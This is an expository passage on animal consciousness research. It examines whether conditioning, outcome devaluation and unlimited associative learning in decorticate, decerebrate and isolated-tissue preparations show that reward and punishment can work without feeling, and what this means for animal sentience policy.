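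Sherrington called these reactions "pseudaffective", which assumes that the cats felt nothing, although they could not report whether they did. His cut left part of the midbrain in place, so someone who accepts Merker's view might suspect that a little feeling remained. But the reactions were fragmentary, whereas cats that have lost the cortex and kept the hypothalamus show a complete display of rage, with an arched back, hissing and clawing. The hypothalamus therefore seems to combine the separate reactions, which it could do whether or not the cat feels angry.

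In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren reported that decerebrate rats reacted to tastes much as normal rats did. Sugar water dripped into their mouths made the rats move their tongues and swallow, while bitter quinine made them gape, shake their heads and let the liquid run out. Jacob Steiner had found something similar in 1973, when he put drops on the tongues of newborn babies. Anencephalic babies made much the same faces as healthy ones, with a relaxed, licking expression for sweet and a grimace for bitter.

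In another 1978 experiment, Grill and Norgren found that decerebrate rats accepted less sugar water when they were already full, so their reactions were not fixed. But after sugar had been followed by illness, normal rats began to reject it, while decerebrate rats kept swallowing it. Outcome devaluation in the lever experiments depends on the kind of change seen in the normal rats. Apparently, a decerebrate rat can react to a taste as good or bad but cannot learn from illness that a good taste has become bad.

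The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who has used these facial reactions for decades to measure pleasure in rats, writes "liking" in quotation marks when he means the reaction and the brain processes that produce it. Without the quotation marks, liking means a pleasure that someone feels. He distinguishes the two partly because anencephalic babies and decerebrate rats show "liking", and he doubts that a brain stem alone can turn it into a conscious feeling. He believes that in an intact brain, other systems, probably including parts of the cortex, turn "liking" into felt pleasure.

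Berridge also has evidence from healthy adults. In an experiment he published in 2005 with Piotr Winkielman and Julia Wilbarger, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who had seen angry ones, but reported no change in mood. Berridge interprets this as an emotional reaction that nobody felt, but the participants might have had a slight feeling that the mood scales missed. They could also taste the drink, so the experiment does not show that pleasure in the drink itself can go unfelt.

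Researchers sensibly put "liking" in quotation marks so that they can study what makes a rat lick its lips without first deciding whether the rat enjoys the sugar. But an experiment that measures only "liking" cannot show whether the rat feels anything.

### What decorticate rats suggest about other animals

In *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* (2022), the philosopher Derek Shiller starts from the contrast between rats, which lose surprisingly little when they lose the cortex, and people, who lose nearly everything. He describes four main ways to make sense of the evidence, and a reader added a fifth in the comments. The last column gives examples of findings that would favour each one.

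| Possibility | Normal rat | Rat without a cortex | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midbrain structures produce experience in people and rats | Conscious | Conscious | Changing midbrain activity changes what people report, even when activity in the cortex stays the same |
| The cortex produces experience in people, and deeper structures do so in rats | Conscious | Conscious | Brain activity that accompanies reported experience in the human cortex appears in the rat's midbrain |
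| Rats have no experiences | Not conscious | Not conscious | Normal rats fail the tests that separate conscious from unconscious perception in people |
| People have two sources of experience, and rats share the deeper one | Conscious | Conscious | Deeper structures in a person show every known sign of experience while the person reports none |
| The cortex produces experience in people and rats (added by a reader) | Conscious | Not conscious | Losing the cortex takes away a rat's conscious perception but leaves it able to detect and learn |

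Only the third and fifth possibilities make a decorticate rat's lever pressing a case of learning without feeling.

Shiller considers the first possibility, Merker's view, more evocative than well supported. The second would mean that consciousness evolved at least twice among our ancestors, first in the midbrain and later in the cortex. If it evolves that readily, it is probably common among animals. The fourth is the hardest to test, because a person could not report a feeling that never reached the cortex.

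Shiller argues that if consciousness needs a cortex, it is hard to see what consciousness would do for a rat, because a rat can feed itself, find its way and avoid pain without a cortex. He concludes that consciousness is either rarer than most people think, perhaps limited to primates, or more widespread, reaching fish and reptiles. The decorticate rats count against the intermediate view that mammals are conscious and other vertebrates are not.

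The fifth possibility would undermine that conclusion, as Shiller acknowledges. He finds it odd that a rat should feel pain when it can avoid harm without feeling it. This is less odd if normal and decorticate rats avoid harm in different ways. When Russell silenced the half of the cortex that rats had used to learn to escape a shock, they had to learn again with the other half. This suggests that a normal rat uses its cortex to learn what to do about pain, even if a rat can manage without one.

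Another reader compared decorticate rats to people with blindsight. Shiller replied that blindsight in people is slight, and that nobody could use it to fetch a glass of water from the kitchen. Shiller may underestimate it. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides and was blind by every ordinary test. He walked down a corridor full of boxes and chairs without touching any of them, and did not know that he had avoided anything. His case shows that skilled, useful behaviour can go on without the experience that normally accompanies it, but it does not show what a midbrain can do alone, because he still had the rest of his cortex.

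Rats with damage only to the anterior cingulate cortex stopped avoiding a place where researchers stimulated an oversensitive paw, yet rats without any cortex quickly learn to avoid a source of shocks. It seems strange that losing more of the brain should impair pain avoidance less. Shiller suggests an explanation like the one for Sprague's cats, in which a damaged cortex interferes with a midbrain that could otherwise do the task. The tasks also differed. One set of rats had to give up the dark, which rats prefer, to protect a sore paw, while the other only had to keep away from an object. Giving decorticate rats the choice between light and dark would be a fairer comparison.

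Repeating Cowey and Stoerig's monkey experiment with rats that had lost the visual cortex on one side could help distinguish the second possibility from the fifth. If a rat could still locate lights on the affected side to get food but classified them as blanks, its conscious sight would seem to depend on the cortex, as ours does. If it classified them as lights, its midbrain might be enough for conscious sight. The experiment would test only sight, however, and a rat could need its cortex to see a light but not to feel a shock.

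## Whether reward and punishment need feeling in order to work

A rat without a cortex clearly learns from rewards, but it is uncertain whether it feels them. The table shows what the people, animals and tissue in the main cases learned, and how likely it is that they lacked awareness. It leaves out the adults who could not report what they had learned, because nearly all of them could reflect and feel.

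| Case | Simple association | Trace conditioning | Reversal or inhibition | Learning from consequences | Sensitivity to outcome devaluation | Reflective awareness absent? | Sentience absent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic people | Yes | Yes | Yes, often more slowly | Yes | Yes, on average | Not in most; unknown in some who do not speak | No |
| Children with little or no cortex | Yes, in infants | Untested | Untested | Probably; parents report switch use | Untested | Probably | Disputed |
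| Rats and rabbits without a neocortex | Yes | Unclear | Yes, in rabbits | Yes, in rats | Untested | Very probably | Disputed |
| Decerebrate mammals | Yes | Yes, but poorly across half a second | Untested | Untested | Untested | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Isolated turtle brain stem | Yes | Only across 20 milliseconds | Untested | Impossible in this set-up | Impossible in this set-up | Almost certainly | Very probably |
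| Rat spinal cord below a cut | Yes | Untested | Untested | Yes | Untested | Almost certainly | Very probably |
| Snail ganglia in a dish | Yes | Untested | Untested | Yes | Untested | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Cultured neurons playing Pong | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes, but without a yoked control | Untested | Almost certainly | Very probably |

In general, researchers have demonstrated simpler learning in the cases where we can be surer that feeling is absent, partly because hardly anyone has tested the isolated tissue on harder tasks. Only the autistic children have taken an outcome devaluation test, and there is no good reason to doubt that they can feel.

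### Three claims about feeling

Someone who says that reward and punishment do not need feeling could mean any of three things:

1. Some learning from reward and punishment works without feeling.
2. All such learning could work without feeling.
3. In ordinary animals, all such learning does work without feeling.

The severed spinal cord is good evidence that some of this learning works without feeling, and learning under anaesthesia is further evidence. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, cite experiments in which anaesthetised rats, mice and sheep learned to avoid a food or to connect a tone with a shock. The drugs may not have removed all experience, and human volunteers under propofol failed to learn a trace-conditioning task. But these animals had whole brains, so their learning also suggests that some learning mechanisms in a normal brain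 can work without feeling.

None of the cases shows that all learning from reward and punishment could work without feeling. That would require a case that probably lacks feeling but shows the most flexible kind of learning, in which an animal acts on what it currently wants. The devaluation column has no such case. The best support for the idea that all such learning could work without feeling comes from computer programs, which can learn flexibly and which few people believe have feelings.

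The claim about ordinary animals is even harder to support, because two systems can do the same job in different ways. A person who multiplies two numbers in their head is aware of doing it, even though a pocket calculator multiplies without awareness. Similarly, a whole rat may learn to avoid a shock because it hurts, even if a spinal cord can learn to avoid the same shock without feeling. Researchers therefore have to study whole rats to find out how they learn.

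### Outcome devaluation step by step

A careful version of the outcome devaluation test has five steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it wants no more, or makes it ill after it has eaten some.
3. The experimenter offers the rat both foods, to check that it now prefers the sugar water.
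4. The rat goes back to the levers, which no longer deliver anything.
5. The experimenter counts the presses on each lever.

The second lever is a control, because a rat that feels full or sick may press both levers less. The levers deliver nothing in the test because a rat that got a pellet it now disliked could learn on the spot to stop pressing. Without rewards, the rat can favour the sugar lever only by combining what it learned about the levers in step 1 with what it learned about the pellets in step 2.

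In an experiment published in 1982, Christopher Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others earn 500, and then made the pellets unattractive. Only the rats with less practice pressed less afterwards.

Some arithmetic shows how the two kinds of rat could differ. Suppose half of all presses bring a pellet, and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. A goal-directed rat works out the value of a press when it needs it:

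value of a press = chance of a pellet × current worth of a pellet = 0.5 × 10 = 5

If the pellet's worth falls to 0, the value of a press immediately falls to 0 too. A rat acting from habit, however, stores only the resulting value, 5, and corrects it a little after each press. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first unrewarded press lowers the stored value from 5 to 4.5. The stored value of the sugar lever falls in the same way, so the rat has no reason to favour either lever.

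A short computer program could carry out both calculations, and it would pass the devaluation test using the first. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that even human decisions based on beliefs and desires can be explained by associations. On one such account, the thought of a goal calls to mind the action that once achieved it. On another, the thought of a possible action calls to mind its result, and the person then judges whether that result is worth having. Neither account mentions feeling. But passing the test does not show how an animal learns what a reward is now worth, and feeling could matter in that learning.

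Failing a devaluation test is poor evidence that an animal cannot feel. Lambrechts and colleagues cite research in which children under two showed no lasting devaluation effect, but few people would conclude from this that one-year-olds feel no pleasure or pain.

### The cortex and goal-directed action

In rats, passing the devaluation test normally depends on the cortex. In an experiment Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau published in 2003, each rat practised one action a lot and another only a little. After eating their fill of a food, normal rats stopped working for it if they had practised the action only a little, but kept working if they had practised it a lot. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, adjusted neither action, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex adjusted both.

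The rats with prelimbic damage had still learned to press. So had the mice mentioned earlier that lost part of the premotor cortex, but they kept pressing after the experimenters made the food less attractive. An animal can therefore appear to work for a reward normally without taking account of its current value.

Rats still pass the devaluation test if researchers damage the prelimbic cortex after training, so this region seems to matter for learning what an action produces but not for using that knowledge later. Balleine and Dickinson reported in 2000 that rats with damage to the part of the insular cortex that handles taste failed the usual test without rewards. When the levers delivered food again, these rats pressed less for the food that had lost its value. They apparently noticed the food's new value when they tasted it but could not recall it when the food was absent.

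These results suggest that rats without a neocortex press levers mainly out of habit, but nobody has tested this. Goal-directed pressing also requires part of the striatum, which survives decortication. A damaged cortex may do more harm than a missing one, as with Sprague's cats. A devaluation test on decorticate rats would be worthwhile. If they passed, their pressing would be much more like a normal rat's, and the case that they enjoy the milk would be somewhat stronger.

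### Whether an animal must taste a food to know its worth

In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine set out a theory of how goal-directed animals learn what a reward is worth. They argue that a rat that is no longer hungry has to eat the food in that state and discover that it is less good before the part of its mind that plans its actions values the food less. They call this incentive learning.

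*Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, describes an experiment that supports the theory. The researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then fed them well and tested them without rewards. The well-fed rats pressed as much as hungry ones unless they had previously eaten the pellets when not hungry. Since that experience made rats press less after the same training, the rats that kept pressing were not simply acting from habit.

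Dickinson illustrates the theory with a story about himself. On a holiday in Sicily he discovered that he loved watermelon, and later drank so much wine that he was sick. The next day he went looking for another watermelon. When he bit into it, he found that it now disgusted him. His body had already developed the aversion, but it did not affect his plans until he tasted the fruit.

Incentive learning does not by itself show that an animal has to feel anything. A robot might also need to sample a fuel before it could record how well the fuel worked. Dickinson and Balleine went further and suggested that conscious feeling connects the two systems. In their view, the planning system represents the fact that the lever brings pellets but has no direct access to the body's needs. Hunger makes the pellets taste good, the rat feels the pleasure, and the planning system records the pellets as worth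 having. Paul and colleagues describe this as combining a reward's value with its identity, so that the rat knows both that something good is coming and that it is food, not water.

*An Interface Problem*, a set of lecture slides about the theory, suggests an advantage of this arrangement over one in which hunger sets the value of food directly. If people and rats are aware of states such as hunger and revulsion, their preferences can reflect those states without being fixed by them. The slides quote Dickinson and Balleine's remark that goal-directed actions are in this way "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation". For example, a person who is not hungry can still shop for dinner.

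In 1995, Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague tested whether nausea causes the learning in a case like the watermelon. They trained rats to work for two rewards and made the rats ill after both. The rats then tasted both rewards again, one of them under ondansetron, a drug that reduces nausea. When tested, they worked more for the reward they had tasted under the drug. The second tasting evidently affected how much they valued each reward. But the drug would also have prevented any unfelt bodily reaction that normally accompanies nausea, so the experiment could not show that the rats had to feel sick to value a reward less.

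Other evidence shows that a brain can sometimes revalue a reward without sampling it again. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge described rats that learned to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea when a certain lever appeared. They hated the water and moved away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to create a strong need for salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it.

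Dickinson and Balleine's theory allows for this result. They distinguish between the pull of a signal, which can change with the body's needs at once, and the value of a goal, which the animal has to learn. The salt lever was a signal, and the rats did not have to do anything to get the salt. The blog post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* questions such explanations because the distinction between classical and operant conditioning matters to experimenters but may not matter to a rat. The experiments on hunger suggest that it does matter to some extent, since the same change in need alters one kind of behaviour immediately and the other only after experience. Still, the salt experiment shows that a rat's brain can connect a remembered taste with a new need without a new pleasure, so feeling is not the only possible way to make the connection.

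Something unconscious might also connect the two systems. *Affective Neuroscience Of Pleasure* (2008) likewise treats pleasure as a link between sensation and goal-directed action, but counts a "liking" reaction as pleasure whether or not anyone feels it. If an unfelt reaction can update the value of a goal, Dickinson and Balleine could be right about how incentive learning works but mistaken that it requires consciousness.

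Studies of people could help to settle this because people can describe what they feel. Paul and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that people need conscious feelings for goal-directed learning. A researcher could look for a treatment that changes how much of a drink people consume but not how much they say they enjoy it, then test whether they work less hard for the drink when it is absent. If only changes in reported enjoyment affected how hard people later worked for the drink, the theory would have much better support.

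### Unlimited associative learning

Dickinson and Balleine connect feeling with one ability, but Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think a combination of learning abilities is better evidence of consciousness. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016) call this combination unlimited associative learning (UAL) in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*. They use "minimal consciousness" to mean having any experience at all, such as seeing red or feeling pain, even without being able to think about it.

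Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five abilities that make up UAL:

- **Compound stimuli.** The animal can learn about a combination of features, such as a buzzing object with black and yellow stripes, and not just about each feature separately.
- **Novel stimuli.** It can learn about things that trigger no reflex and have no previous associations.
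- **Second-order conditioning.** Once a tone has come to signal food, the animal can learn that a light signals the tone, and so on in a chain.
- **Trace conditioning.** It can learn across a gap in time.
- **Revaluation.** It adapts quickly when something good becomes bad or the reverse, as in outcome devaluation.

Learning about compound signals can require more than adding up the values of their parts. Suppose a light alone means a shock and a tone alone means a shock, but the two together mean food. An animal that only added the two values, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, would be most afraid when food was coming, because both values are negative. To predict the food, it has to treat the combination as a separate signal.

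The argument from UAL to consciousness is modelled on research into the origin of life. Scientists disagree about what life is, but most would accept that anything with enough features such as metabolism, growth and reproduction is alive. The theoretical chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single ability that requires all of these features, and proposed the ability to pass on an unlimited variety of inherited traits. Birch and colleagues similarly list eight features that they think together guarantee consciousness in a living thing. These include making information available throughout the brain, binding features into objects, selective attention, evaluating things as good or bad, and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that an animal needs all eight for UAL. If both claims are right, an animal with UAL is conscious.

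The 2016 paper also claimed that each feature on its slightly shorter list is necessary for consciousness. The 2020 version dropped this claim, which makes the argument easier to defend. It also means that the presence of UAL can show that an animal is conscious, but its absence can't rule consciousness out.

Ginsburg and Jablonka believe that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees), and octopuses and their close relatives have unlimited associative learning (UAL). Nobody has proved this even for rats. Researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compound stimuli in rats, but in separate experiments. Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that required an animal to use several of these abilities at once.

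### Which preparations have it

None of the isolated tissue comes close to meeting Bronfman and colleagues' criteria. They exclude even the whole sea snail *Aplysia*, because they think it can only strengthen links that already exist. The severed spinal cord has a similar limitation, since its signal already made the leg bend slightly before training. The turtle brain stem comes somewhat closer, because its signal triggered no response before training, but it has learned about only one signal, with a very short gap between the signal and what followed.

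Decerebrate animals have learned through trace conditioning, but nobody has shown that they have the other abilities in the combination. Decorticate rabbits have learned conditioned inhibition, which looks like learning about a compound, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain it by adding the associative strengths of the individual stimuli. Nobody has tested decorticate animals for second-order conditioning or revaluation. Meister's maze-running mutant mice would be good candidates for such tests.

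If one of these mice passed every test, those who take UAL as a marker of consciousness would have to conclude that it was conscious, as Merker would expect. Someone convinced that consciousness needs a cortex would instead reject UAL as a marker. The result would not show who was right, but anyone who held both views would have to give one up.

### Objections to the argument from UAL

The weakest step in the argument is from UAL to the eight features. Birch and colleagues say that UAL plausibly requires "some basic form" of nearly every feature. But it is much harder to accept that basic versions guarantee consciousness than that the full human versions together do. A simple robot could have some basic form of attention and a way to tell its own movements from those of other objects. The argument works only if the versions that UAL requires are rich enough to guarantee consciousness, and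 nobody has shown that they are.

Higher-order theories such as Carruthers's also require an animal to represent its own mental states, so on these theories the eight features would not be enough. Bermond would presumably agree. Birch and colleagues reply that there is no convincing evidence for this extra requirement.

Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, argues that the problem extends beyond higher-order theories. Birch holds that people can accept abilities such as trace conditioning as evidence of consciousness whichever theory they hold. Gottlieb argues that trace conditioning clearly counts as such evidence on only a few theories. If so, a researcher who relies on it has in effect already chosen between theories. The objection is fair, and it also applies to other signs, such as a smile or a cry, which count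 for more on some theories than on others.

In *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* (Birch, Broom and colleagues, 2022), Marta Halina, David Harrison and Colin Klein question whether the five abilities belong together. The abilities may occur in the same animals without sharing a cause, which would make them a "clutter" rather than a cluster. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka propose testing this by studying brain damage. If the abilities depend on shared mechanisms, damage that impairs one should impair the others. Rabbits without a hippocampus provide some support for shared mechanisms, because they have trouble with reversal as well as with trace conditioning. Rats with prelimbic damage fail devaluation tests, but it would be useful to know how they do on second-order conditioning.

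UAL also predicts that people can learn only simple things about a signal they do not consciously perceive. Skora and colleagues found no learning from hidden signals, which is consistent with the prediction but does not show that simple learning is possible without awareness. The sleepers who learned to sniff at a tone before a smell are harder for UAL to explain, because their task had a gap between the tone and the smell. Defenders of UAL could say that the sleepers were dimly aware of the tones, but they would need independent evidence of that.

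A further difficulty is that a computer program may be able to learn in all five ways without consciousness. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka answer that conscious people would have designed the program, so it could not have existed in a world where consciousness had never evolved. With this answer, they can keep their claim about evolution. But an unconscious program with UAL would still show that such learning can work without feeling, and defenders of UAL would have to explain why a similar mechanism could not have evolved.

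### Learning as one sign of sentience

Many philosophers think that an animal's interests matter morally because it can suffer or enjoy its life. On this view, an animal's learning matters only as evidence that it can feel. A rabbit that feels pain matters just as much even if cerebellar damage prevents it from learning to blink at a tone.

Simple conditioning is weak evidence of feeling, because severed spinal cords, and probably the turtle tissue, can be conditioned without feeling anything. A failure to learn is also weak evidence that an animal lacks feeling, because sentient animals often fail too. Suppose an animal has an even chance of being sentient, and that sentient animals fail a certain test half the time while non-sentient ones always fail. An animal that fails the test still has a one in three chance of being sentient. Failure is even weaker evidence when a brain injury could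 have destroyed the animal's ability to learn but not to feel.

For this reason, researchers look for several signs at once. In 2021 Birch and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on octopuses, crabs and related animals for the British government. They used eight criteria, only one of which was learning:

| What the reviewers looked for | Examples |
|---|---|
| Suitable anatomy (three criteria) | Sensors that detect harm; brain regions that combine information; connections between the two |
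| Effects of drugs (one criterion) | An anaesthetic or painkiller changes the response to harm |
| Flexible behaviour (two criteria) | Weighing harm against reward; tending a wound |
| Learning (one criterion) | Linking a harmful event with a neutral signal, or learning a new way to avoid harm |
| Wanting relief (one criterion) | An injured animal seeks out a painkiller |

The severed spinal cord of a rat would meet the learning criterion, and it receives signals from sensors that detect harm. Numbing it also changes how it responds to shocks. But it has no brain regions to combine information, and nobody has shown that it weighs a shock against a reward or seeks relief. Using several criteria like these helps to distinguish the cord from a crab, whereas a test of learning alone might not.

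Weighing harm against reward is often considered better evidence of feeling than simple learning is. Paul and colleagues describe hermit crabs that preferred large shells but moved to smaller ones if the large shells gave them strong enough shocks. The physiologist Michel Cabanac has argued that animals need pleasure as a common currency to compare, for example, food with warmth. This is reasonable, but a common currency need not be felt. Shoppers compare bread with shoes by price, and a brain might compare food with warmth by the firing rates of its cells. Paul and colleagues suggest testing first whether people need conscious feelings to make such trade-offs.

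Andrew Crump, a contributor to the collection by Birch, Broom and colleagues, proposes a way to strengthen the evidence from learning. Based on Clark and Squire's experiments, he counts trace conditioning, but not delay conditioning, as evidence of consciousness. Later results have made that contrast doubtful, but his proposal adds another test. A researcher would first use a test like Cowey and Stoerig's to find signals that an animal can detect but classifies as absent. If those signals still supported delay conditioning in that animal but no longer supported trace conditioning or other complex learning, these latter kinds of learning would depend on something much like conscious perception in people. This would be far better evidence than learning alone, though it would concern perception more than pain.

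In *Evaluating Animal Consciousness* (2025), Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo also recommend combining evidence. Researchers would identify features that accompany conscious experience in people and then look for them in other animals. Each feature raises or lowers the probability that an animal is conscious, but none is decisive. Several findings together can be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a single unconscious mechanism could produce more than one of them.

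People who farm or experiment on animals cannot wait until it is nearly certain whether the animals can feel. Browning and Birch cite an estimate that farmers raise at least 250 billion crabs, shrimp and other decapod crustaceans a year. If these animals can feel, treating them as though they can't could cause enormous suffering, whereas protecting them unnecessarily would mainly cost money. Browning and Birch therefore favour precautions proportionate to the risk. Britain included decapods in its animal sentience law in 2022. Birch has proposed that one credible sign of sentience should be enough to justify precautions, but some critics would require at least two.

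If learning from a shock counted as a credible sign, a rule that required only one sign would also cover severed spinal cords and perhaps Kagan's neurons. Browning and Birch give the example of a single-celled paramecium, which backs away from acid but which few people think is in pain, because it has no nervous system. They point out that we have no agreed theory of which missing parts should cancel the evidence from behaviour. The lack of a connected brain is a good reason to discount learning in a severed spinal cord. A decorticate rat's missing cortex is a much weaker reason, because the structures that Merker thinks produce feeling are still there. Experimenters should therefore give the rat pain relief as they would a normal one.
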